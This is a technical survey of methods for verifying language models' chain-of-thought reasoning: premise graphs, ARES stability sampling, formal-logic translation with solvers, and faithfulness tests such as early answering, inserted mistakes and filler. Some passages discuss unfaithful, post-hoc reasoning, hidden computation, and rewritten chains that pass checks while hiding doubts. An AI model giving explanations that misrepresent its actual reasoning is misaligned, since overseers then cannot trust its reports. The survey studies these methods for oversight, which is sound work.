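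They tried two ways of finding a step's premises. In the first, they showed a model everything up to the step and asked for all the premises at once. In the second, they asked about each earlier step separately. This took many more calls and worked less well, because the models also marked indirect premises, the premises of premises. With the first method, Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the premises on four sets of maths problems, and GPT-4o found 90% to 94%. Between a fifth and a third of the premises Llama listed were unnecessary. Extra premises only give the judge more to read, so they matter less than missing ones, which can make a good step impossible to verify.

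The check then has three parts:

1. A model looks at the step alone for mathematical errors.
2. It looks at the step with its premises, and nothing else from the chain, for logical inconsistencies.
3. A program follows the arrows. If a step has passed both checks but rests on a faulty premise, the program marks it as an "accumulation error", Mukherjee and colleagues' name for a propagated error.

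In the algebra example, step 3 passes the first two checks but then fails because step 2 failed, so the judge doesn't have to detect that x = 5 is unacceptable.

To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve the problems and OpenAI's o1-preview label the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found mistakes in the premise labels of 4 and the error labels of 5. For solutions to school maths problems that ended in a wrong answer, the table gives the percentage of steps each judge classified correctly.

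| Judge and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole chain so far | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, whole chain so far | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The shorter context probably doesn't explain all of the large gain in the last column. In the baseline the judge had to detect accumulation errors, whereas in PARC the program identifies them from the graph. The middle column is better evidence that hiding irrelevant steps helps.

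The method also raises more false alarms. On fully correct solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and on the school problems Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 91.9% to 65.4%. When the checker wrongly rejects a step, it labels every step that rests on that one an accumulation error. The method did better on errors that GPT-4o had planted than on errors the solver had made itself (86.7% against 65.2% on the school problems, with GPT-4o as the judge), so benchmarks of planted errors may overstate how well a checker works.

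### Prose, long traces and late symptoms

Premises are easy to find in algebra, but Fang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Graph of Verification* (2026) that searching for a minimal set of them is fragile in ordinary prose, where it is often unclear what a sentence rests on. For such text, they check each paragraph against all the earlier paragraphs that have passed, and stop at the first failure. They tested this method on school maths problems from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. With Qwen2.5-32B, it scored an F1 of 78.1, against 70.0 for PARC and 59.8 for a judge that assesses the whole chain. F1 here combines the share of correct solutions that the checker passes with the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error. With Qwen2.5-72B, PARC scored 74.1, slightly below the whole-chain judge's 75.6.

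Fang and colleagues use minimal premises themselves when the dependencies are explicit. Their other test is a triangle of additions in which each number is the sum of two numbers in the row above. With eight numbers in the top row, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 98.1 when shown only the two numbers being added, compared with 49.5 for the whole triangle at once.

Long reasoning traces are even harder to check because they contain false starts and corrections. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) combine PARC's premise finding with web searches to check facts and a logic solver to check inferences. On 13 traces, their system caught 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Its F1 was 0.386, below the 0.470 that GPT-5 reached with a plain prompt. Chen and colleagues favoured recall because they judged that a person can dismiss a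 false alarm more easily than find a missed error. The searches and the solver may have contributed as much to the low precision as the premise finding did.

All these methods check a step against what came before it. But the first step to fail such a check may not be the one that introduced the error, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. A doctor's early guess at a diagnosis may be reasonable given the symptoms so far, and the problem appears only when a later step conflicts with it. Their method therefore also checks whether each step is a good basis for the next one. When a step is consistent with the earlier steps but fails this second check, the method splits it into smaller parts, lists possible sources of the error, and tests whether rewriting each one removes the inconsistency. On medical reasoning with Qwen2.5-32B, it found the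 first error in 40.0% of faulty chains, compared with 27.6% for Fang and colleagues' method and 25.3% for PARC. But it accepted only 71.1% of the correct chains, compared with 81.8% for Fang and colleagues' method and 88.0% for PARC.

Wang and colleagues also retested PARC on the school problems with four models. It found the first error more often than a whole-chain judge with two of the models and less often with the other two. On present evidence, PARC helps with propagated errors in clean derivations, but it is doubtful whether it beats a good judge elsewhere.

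### ARES: keeping each claim in proportion to its support

PARC hides earlier steps because they are irrelevant, whereas Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), a method by You and colleagues, hides them because they are doubtful. ARES divides a chain into base claims, which come from the question or source text, and derived claims, which the model adds. An entailment model then scores from 0 to 1 how strongly a set of premises supports a claim. In the experiments, the entailment model is usually a language model that chooses among seven labels, from "very unlikely" (0) to "very likely" (1).

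Some earlier claims will have middling scores. Keeping a claim with a score of 0.6 as a premise treats it as established, and dropping it treats it as refuted. ARES does each some of the time:

1. Include each base claim with a preset probability, 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. Score the first derived claim against the included claims only.
3. Include that claim with a probability equal to its score.
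4. Do the same for the next derived claim, and so on to the end of the chain.
5. Repeat the whole run many times and average the scores that each claim received.

The average is the claim's stability. Suppose a step rests on one doubtful premise, which is present in 90% of runs. The entailment model gives the step 0.95 with the premise and 0.2 without it. Its stability is

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.2=0.875$$

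If another step rests only on this one, and scores 0.9 with it and 0.1 without it, its stability is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80, so doubt accumulates along the chain. If the original premise had scored 0, the first step would have scored only 0.2, however well it followed from the premise. In the chain of made-up rules, ARES gave 0 to the step from AZ to SG and to the step from SG to C6, which the judge had got wrong.

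In general, for $n$ base claims, the stability of the $k$-th derived claim is

$$\tau_k=\sum_{\alpha}\Pr[\alpha]\;\mathcal{E}\bigl(C(\alpha),C_{n+k}\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the entailment model, $\alpha$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which earlier claims are in, and $C(\alpha)$ is the set of claims that are in. If base claim $i$ has inclusion probability $p_i$, the base claims contribute

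$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i^{\alpha_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\alpha_i}$$

to $\Pr[\alpha]$. (The paper prints the second exponent as $\alpha_i$, which is a misprint.) Each earlier derived claim contributes its score if it is in and one minus its score if it is out.

Within each run, a dropped claim stays dropped, so two steps that rest on the same doubtful premise lose it together. ARES therefore avoids multiplying step confidences as if errors were independent. It also doesn't require extracting the links between claims, because the entailment model receives every claim that has not been dropped. However, the text must be split into claims first, and ARES cannot locate an error within a claim.

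### What the sampling bound guarantees

With ten earlier claims there are already 1,024 combinations to sum over, which is why ARES samples. You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For one claim, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of $N$ independent scores between 0 and 1 misses its true value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For $m$ derived claims, the chance that any of the averages misses is at most $m$ times that. Requiring the result to be no more than $\delta$ gives

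$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Ten steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure require ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 runs. You et al. accept a 10% chance of failure and use 265. Longer chains need few extra runs (35 more for twenty steps), but halving the tolerance quadruples the number. Many runs repeat the same combination of premises, so by reusing scores ARES needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of samples.

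The guarantee bounds only the sampling error, which is the gap between the estimated averages and what the formula would give if someone worked through every combination with this entailment model. If the model gives 1.0 to a bad inference every time, the stability will be 1.0 and the bound will still hold. Conformal filtering, by contrast, ties its error rate to labelled answers. ARES also uses labelled examples, to choose the score below which a step counts as an error, but the theorem doesn't cover that choice. The method also doesn't check whether the base claims are true.

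Entailment models do make such mistakes. You and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B frequently accepted whatever claim came next. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tested model judges on altered steps, reports that when o4-mini wrongly accepted a step, it tended to affirm that the step "directly follows" without checking it rigorously. o4-mini did better on steps with concrete mathematical content than on steps made of procedural phrases such as "let" or "substitute".

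### Where ARES helps

You and colleagues tested ARES on four benchmarks. PRMBench contains maths solutions, some altered to include errors, and DeltaBench contains long reasoning traces. They built the other two. ClaimTrees contains the chains of made-up rules, each with one rule missing, and CaptainCookRecipes contains recipes, each with one ingredient missing. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for sound steps and the F1 for unsound ones, so a checker can't do well by approving everything.

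| Benchmark | Model | ARES | Step judged on all earlier claims | Whole-chain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.480 | 0.502 |
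| CaptainCookRecipes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | Qwen3-4B | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.366 |

The paper's main figure of 72.1% is the mean of the four GPT-4o-mini results. The mean for Qwen3-4B is about 59%. On PRMBench, ARES does no better than asking a model to judge the whole chain, and with Qwen3-4B it does worse. On DeltaBench with GPT-4o-mini, ARES easily beats the whole-chain judge. Judging each step given all the earlier claims, including doubtful ones, does too, so the benefit there comes from going step by step.

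Dropping doubtful claims helps most on ClaimTrees, and the advantage grows with chain length. On chains of 50 steps, ARES still reached 0.89 in its best setting, while the whole-chain judge fell to 0.39. ClaimTrees is also the benchmark whose design best suits ARES, because it counts everything after the missing rule as unsound, as ARES does. You et al. say that error propagation is limited in the natural datasets and that annotators did not always label it. When they inserted errors that no later step relied on, most of the step-by-step methods and the whole-chain judge did about as well as ARES. I expect ARES to be worth using on long derivations with many dependent steps, and to add little on short ones.

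The choice of entailment model can also shrink the gain. With a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, ARES scored 0.733 on ten-step ClaimTrees chains. Without ARES, the same model scored 0.715 when it judged each step given all the earlier claims, and 0.594 when used in the ordinary way.

### Whether each step is grounded in the source

ARES takes the source text as given and checks what follows from it. Many explanations go wrong earlier, by misreporting the source. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label individual steps to identify such errors. Ten models answered questions about supplied passages. Some questions required linking facts across several passages, and others required reasoning from a single one. A step counts as "faithful" if the passages support every claim it introduces, either directly or by valid deduction. The label therefore combines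 groundedness with part of soundness.

The test set has 437 explanations and 2,044 steps. Two annotators labelled each step independently, and their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the explanations with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This percentage can't be generalised to all explanations, because Pham and colleagues selected cases on which model judges had disagreed.

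The selection also makes the test hard. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored an F1 of 81.5 at detecting unfaithful steps, and GPT-5.4 scored 78.5. Judging one step at a time did not reliably help. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 74.6 to 75.6, but Gemma 4 31B dropped from 77.5 to 67.3. The judge still saw all the preceding steps, so this comparison did not test whether showing it only the premises would help.

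A model's steps can also become less grounded as its answers improve. When Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward for correct answers alone, its answers improved on both kinds of question, but its average step score, as judged by a larger Qwen model, fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for grounded steps raised the score to 74.6 and improved the answers further.

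GRACE's annotators compare one text with another, as the judges in PARC and ARES do, and nobody changes a step to see whether the model's answer changes. A "faithful" label therefore does not show what the model computed. If a model produces an answer memorized in training and then finds passages that support it, the annotators will still mark its steps faithful. Pham and colleagues distinguish this "context faithfulness" from "process faithfulness" and claim to measure only the first.

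## Translating steps into formal logic

In PARC and ARES, a language model judges whether a step follows from its premises, and it sometimes accepts a step that doesn't. A logic solver is much more reliable because it computes whether a set of formulas can all be true together, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. But explanations are written in ordinary language, so a language model still has to translate them into formulas, and it usually also has to supply premises that the explanation left out. Both tasks introduce errors.

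### How VeriCoT checks a chain

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a checker of this kind for legal and biomedical explanations as well as logic puzzles. VeriCoT goes through a chain of thought in order and keeps a growing set of established statements, $K$, which starts out empty. For each step:

1. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments) writes the step as a formula $F$ in first-order logic, a formal language with names for things, symbols for their properties and relations, and expressions for "not", "and", "if", "all" and "some". It reuses the symbols from earlier steps and adds new ones if those don't suffice.
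2. A solver called Z3 checks whether $K$ and $F$ can be true together. If they can't, the step contradicts what came before.
3. Z3 checks whether $K$ and the negation of $F$ can be true together. If they can't, $K$ entails $F$ and the step passes.
4. If neither test settles the matter, the language model proposes premises from the question, the source documents or common sense, and translates those too. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with $K$ and repeats the entailment test with the rest.
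5. Optionally, a model judges the added premises. It checks whether the source supports each premise that supposedly came from there, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable.

A step can fail in three ways. It is untranslatable if the model can't express it in the formal language, contradictory if $K$ rules it out, and ungrounded if the model finds no consistent set of premises that entails it. "Ungrounded" is narrower here than "not grounded in the source", because a step that rests only on common sense can pass. The chain passes only if every step does.

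Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about benefits. A document contains the rule that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023.

| Step | Formula | Premise the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same facts, from the question |
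| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | For all x and y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | For all x, if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then Qualifies(x) | The same rule with "< 21", from the document |
| Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(charlie) | None |

When VeriCoT reaches the second step, $K$ contains a birth year but nothing about ages, so the step neither follows from $K$ nor contradicts it. With the common-sense premise added, the step follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step follows from the document's rule, which is broader. The last step follows from the others.

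Feng and colleagues add that if the second step had put Charlie at 15 at most, VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction with the common-sense premise. This is a mistake, because the premise sets only an upper limit of 18, and a Charlie aged 14 would satisfy both statements. The step would lack support, so the right label is "ungrounded". A contradiction would also need a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which would make Charlie 17 or 18.

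The label therefore depends on which premises the model has added. Another of the paper's examples comes from ProofWriter, a set of puzzles made of simple facts and rules. One step of the explanation includes the correct claim that the mouse eats the tiger, but also the claim that there are no other eating relationships, which is false because the puzzle has a rabbit that eats a dog. VeriCoT labels this step ungrounded. Z3 could not detect the conflict because the model had never added the fact about the rabbit to $K$. "Contradictory" means in conflict with the premises collected so far, which may be only part of the source.

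The steps after the faulty one passed. VeriCoT's printed algorithm adds even ungrounded steps to $K$, so later steps can build on them, whereas PARC would have marked those later steps as accumulation errors. This causes no error here, because the later steps need only the mouse and the tiger.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 ProofWriter puzzles, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 tax-law questions from a legal benchmark. In the table, precision is the share of passing chains that end in a correct answer. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

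| Questions | Chains that pass | Precision | Accuracy over all chains | Accuracy of chains that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, a pass lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 24% to 6%, and a failure raises it to 39%. On BioASQ and the tax law set, a failure is almost uninformative, because about four in five failed chains still have the right answer. A pass raises the chance of a right answer by three points on BioASQ and seven on tax law. But only about 86 BioASQ chains passed, so that gain could easily be chance, and the tax law gain is based on about 56 chains.

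The difference probably arises because ProofWriter's sentences are simple enough to translate almost word for word. Legal and biomedical prose is harder to translate and leaves more unsaid, so many failures there probably come from mistranslation or from an unstated premise that the system didn't find. Without premise generation, only 3.3% of ProofWriter chains, 2.9% of BioASQ chains and 0.6% of tax-law chains passed.

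Precision also concerns only the final answers. Nobody labelled the individual steps, so these results don't show how often VeriCoT catches a faulty one.

Feng and colleagues also had the model rewrite its chains using the failure reports. Verification pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but accuracy barely changed (74.1%, 82.0% and 81.4%), and precision on ProofWriter fell to 90.1%.

Two of the paper's examples suggest how this happens. In one, a tax-law explanation said that an employer's being American might have jurisdictional implications. VeriCoT's formal language can't express "might", so it couldn't translate the step. The model dropped the step, and the chain passed. The argument didn't need the remark, but readers of the new version won't learn of the doubt about jurisdiction.

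The other example is about whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. According to the source, they let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and one type, Cx43, lets through macromolecules. The model added as common sense that macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. The original explanation concluded that large therapeutic molecules pass through hemichannels, and Z3 found the contradiction. The rewritten explanation instead argues that hemichannels can be used for drug delivery because Cx43 is a hemichannel and can deliver drugs. This version passed, although its formulas still limit hemichannels to molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, count Cx43 as a hemichannel and let macromolecules through it. The formulas avoid a contradiction only because none of them requires any macromolecules to exist.

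### Partial validation as a confidence signal

VeriCoT rejects a whole chain of reasoning if one step is bad. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) keep the steps a prover can confirm and don't count the rest against the model. They had five models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3, decide whether a statement was true, false or uncertain given some premises. The models also listed their reasoning steps and the support for each one. A model then translated each step and its listed support into formal logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 tried to derive the step from that support. An explanation is fully validated if Prover9 confirms every step, partially validated if it confirms only some, and not validated if it confirms none.

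Validation status predicted whether the model's own answer was right:

| Questions | Partially validated | Fully validated |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 78.5% correct | 87.4% correct |
| ProofWriter | 65.5% correct | 91.3% correct |
| ProverQA (6 to 9 reasoning steps) | 57.1% correct | 65.3% correct |

This signal needs no labelled answers. A lack of validation is most useful as a warning when it affects the link between the proof and the verdict. On these three sets, the models gave a wrong "true" or "false" in 83 of 3,085 answers, and in 58 of those 83 that link had failed validation or was missing. In one case, the model inferred from "Beijing is in northern China" that Beijing is not in southern China. Prover9 rejected this step, which most readers would accept, because no premise makes north and south mutually exclusive. The official answer is "uncertain".

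Full validation can also be misleading. On ProverQA, more than a third of the answers with fully validated steps are wrong. Canoğlu and Qara found that models often take a few sound steps, stop too early and answer "uncertain". They did so 47.4% of the time on ProverQA questions with a definite answer. Prover9 fully validated 71% of these unfinished explanations, compared with 75% of those for correct definite answers, though the unfinished ones were only about half as long.

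Failures depend a good deal on how the model writes its steps. Prover9 rejected 2.8% of the steps that apply a single if-then rule, 21.5% of those that combine several inferences and 28.7% of paraphrases. It rejected two steps about the restaurant chain Subway because there was no premise that Subway is a restaurant. Difficult questions may also produce messier translations and more wrong answers. So partial validation is a reason to trust an answer less, but it doesn't show that the rejected steps were wrong.

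Prover9 tests each step only against its listed supports, so it can accept a step even if it rejected one of those supports. This happened with 12.8% of the accepted steps on FOLIO. It cannot happen when every step is validated, but in a partially validated explanation a reader has to trace the supports of each accepted step to see whether any were rejected.

A prover can also find a proof only because the translated premises contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. When a model answered "uncertain", Canoğlu and Qara's system used Prover9 to search for a proof from the original premises and the validated steps, and changed the answer if Prover9 found one. Of the 378 changes, 326 were right. Contradictory translations caused 41 of the 52 wrong ones, often because the translation treated an exclusive "either ... or" as allowing both. Another 28 changes also rested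 on contradictory premises but happened to be right. VeriCoT reduces this risk by checking new premises for consistency before it uses them.

### When the translator changes the step

Suppose the explanation had put Charlie at 15 at most, and the translator wrote 18. Z3 would verify a step that the explanation doesn't contain. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent correction, where a faulty step becomes a true formal statement. The opposite failure is error induction, where a valid step becomes a false statement. In semantic drift, the translation changes the step's meaning without causing either of these errors.

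To measure the first two, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from maths solutions that people had marked as error-free, and had GPT-5.2 subtly change each one to make it false. Three model judges found that 97.8% of the changes had done so. Eight models translated the original and altered steps into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A prover then tried to prove each translation and its negation. If it proved the translation of an altered step, the translation no longer contained the error. The measured rates tend to be too low, because the prover sometimes finds neither proof.

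The four translators trained specifically for this task all had high rates of silent correction. Goedel preserved valid steps best of the four, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on three of the four problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training a model to produce provable statements teaches it to repair what it translates. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors less often. Their prompt included an instruction not to correct errors and examples of false statements translated unchanged, which may explain part of their advantage.

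The errors disappear in several ways:

| Corrupted step | What the translator did |
|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun wrote the correct product, 108. |
| The line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 left out the segment and wrote 12 = 12. |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 made the equation an assumption, so that proving it was trivial. |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus made n a natural number. Lean rounds such divisions down, so both sides are 0. |
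| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45) | Kimina made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows. |

Only StepFun corrected the mistake itself. The other translations keep the wrong number or formula and change what surrounds it, which is harder to spot. A reader who compares the step with its translation will see 51 in both and may not notice the type of x.

Error induction, conversely, makes a good explanation look bad. One step gave an identity that holds for the three roots of a particular cubic equation. Herald, another of the specialised translators, turned it into a claim about any three complex numbers whose product is 1. The prover refuted that claim with the numbers 1, −1 and −1. A checker that relied on this translation would attribute the translator's mistake to the explanation.

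The rates may not apply to VeriCoT, which uses a different formal language and works mostly on prose, but its translations can also change the meaning. In the tax-law example, the question was whether a section of the statute applied to Alice employing Bob in 2017. The formula for the conclusion means only that the section covers Bob, leaving out Alice and the year.

### Supplying the missing premises

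Even a perfect translation would lack any premises the explanation left unstated, and how much explanations leave out varies by subject. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) gave a second model only the written steps, without the question, and had it work out the answer using simple tools. When the original answer was correct, the second model recovered it 98% of the time on school maths but only 39% on HotpotQA, where questions require linking facts from several documents. The explanations were not supposed to include intermediate numbers or the final answer, and the second model was not supposed to use outside knowledge. Those rules probably lowered its score most on factual questions, so the gap may overstate how much more the HotpotQA explanations left out.

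Logicians call an argument with unstated premises or an unstated conclusion an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example "the weather report predicts rain, so take an umbrella". Write $r$ for the forecast and $u$ for taking the umbrella. The forecast alone doesn't entail the advice, but adding "if $r$ then $u$" makes the argument valid:

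$$\{r,\; r\to u\}\vdash u$$

Adding a premise can make any argument valid. "The weather report predicts rain, so sell your car" becomes valid with the premise "if the weather report predicts rain, sell your car". A solver can confirm that the conclusion now follows, but not that the added premise is acceptable. In VeriCoT, only a language model judges that. It rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, and 77% to 81% of them necessary for the step they supported, depending on the set of questions.

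The tax-law explanation shows how a premise can assume the point at issue. One step was that the section covers all agricultural labour. To support it, the model added, as common sense, the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. The coverage of a tax statute isn't common sense, and here it was nearly the whole question. VeriCoT flagged only the explanation's remark about jurisdiction.

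Feng and Hunter's experiments show how much the verdict can depend on the supplied premises. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 the premise and claim of each argument and had it write one, two or three statements linking them. A program translated all the statements into logic, treating similar expressions as equal, and tested whether the claim followed. The table gives the share of the 250 arguments in each set that passed this test.

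| Added premises | ANLI (short stories) | ARCT (debate arguments) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28% |
| The dataset's own | 52% | 29% |
| One from the model | 62% | 48% |
| Two from the model | 66% | 50% |
| Three from the model | 72% | 56% |

The explicit premises and claims stayed the same throughout, so the increase comes from the premises that the model wrote when given the claim. Feng and Hunter also tested chains that the model had written to lead away from the claim, and the program did not approve everything. Its overall accuracy at telling the two kinds of chain apart was highest with three statements. The dataset's own premises, which are meant to complete the arguments, barely helped, probably because the translation often failed to connect them to the claim.

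A premise that makes a step valid also may not be the one the model assumed. For example, a model that wrote the unsound step "Canada is a cold country, so it is winter there" may have assumed that cold countries always have winter. A checker looking for acceptable premises could instead add that it is summer in Australia, that Canada is in the other hemisphere and that the hemispheres have opposite seasons. These premises are all true or given in the question, and together they entail that it is winter in Canada. The step would pass even though these premises have nothing to do with Canada being cold.

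## Truncating, corrupting and splitting up the reasoning

An explanation can pass a logic solver's check even if it had no effect on the model's answer. To test whether a model relied on its reasoning, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too.

### Four ways to edit a chain of thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four such tests, each designed to rule out one way a chain of thought could misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

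| Test | Edit | Hypothesis | Evidence against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | The model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning | The answer changes |
| Inserted mistake | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue | The same | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | Reasoning helps only because more tokens allow more computation | Accuracy is no better than without reasoning |
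| Paraphrase | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The wording carries information that human readers can't see | Accuracy stays the same |

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%, one of the options. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. In the paraphrase test, the model that rewords the reasoning is not given the question, so it can't use the question to steer the text towards the right answer.

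Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Filler did not raise accuracy on any set, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed it. The benefit of reasoning therefore seemed to come from its content.

It is unclear how far the filler result extends to later models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that filler did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 either, but that larger models might still learn to use it. The paraphrase result has more recent support. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its reasoning did not make it perform worse.

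The same test name can now refer to different procedures. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain with a single "..." (repeated dots gave less reliable measurements) and count the explanation as faithful if the answer changes. This version of the filler test measures reliance on the text and is no longer a test for hidden computation. For early answering, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) makes one cut that removes part of the text, whereas Lanham and colleagues cut after every sentence.

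### Early answering on the season question

Suppose two models write the same four reasoning steps about Australia and Canada, and both then answer "winter". A researcher stops each model after every step and asks for its answer. The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers "winter" each time.

| Steps shown | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 1 (Australia is in the south) | 0.50 | 0.92 |
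| 1–2 (Canada is in the north) | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 1–3 (the Earth's axis is tilted) | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 1–4 (the seasons are opposite) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score is the area over the curve, which is the space between these values and a flat line at 1. If $m_i$ is the probability of the final answer after $i$ of $n$ steps, and straight lines join the points, then

$$\text{AOC}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_{i-1}+m_i}{2}$$

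For model A, the four averages are 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. Their mean is 0.65, so the score is 0.35. Model B scores 0.05. Over a whole set of questions, the share of answers that match the final one replaces the probability. Some researchers also use early answering to evaluate uncertainty scores.

Model B's answer was almost fixed as "winter" before it wrote anything. Its explanation could be a post-hoc rationalisation, but the model may also have worked through the hemispheres internally first, in which case the explanation is accurate even though it came later. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, but regard it as less trustworthy because nothing forces it to match the earlier computation.

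The score can also miss a step's contribution. Model A stays at 0.70 after step 3, but it might not have written step 4 without step 3.

### Results across tasks and model sizes in 2023

The scores varied a great deal between tasks. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Task | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
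| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On AQuA, reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on the last three tasks. A model can also rely on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

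To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute: how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On six, it also changed its answer more often than smaller models, which gained little from reasoning. When models added 2 to 16 numbers, their answers stayed the same more often if the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

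### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Another response is to change how the model reasons. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three procedures, using a model from the Claude 1.3 family. The first was an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model wrote sub-questions and answered them one after another in the same context, meaning that it could see the original question and everything written so far. The third, factored decomposition, used separate contexts:

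1. The model reads the question and lists sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. It answers each sub-question that is ready in a fresh context, without the original question or the other sub-questions.
3. It puts those answers into the remaining sub-questions and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It reads the original question again, together with all the sub-questions and answers, and chooses an option.

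To answer "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", the model generates a separate question about each band's founding year and then compares 1996 with 2004.

| Measure, averaged over four sets of questions | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Early-answering score (out of 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
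| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy under a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

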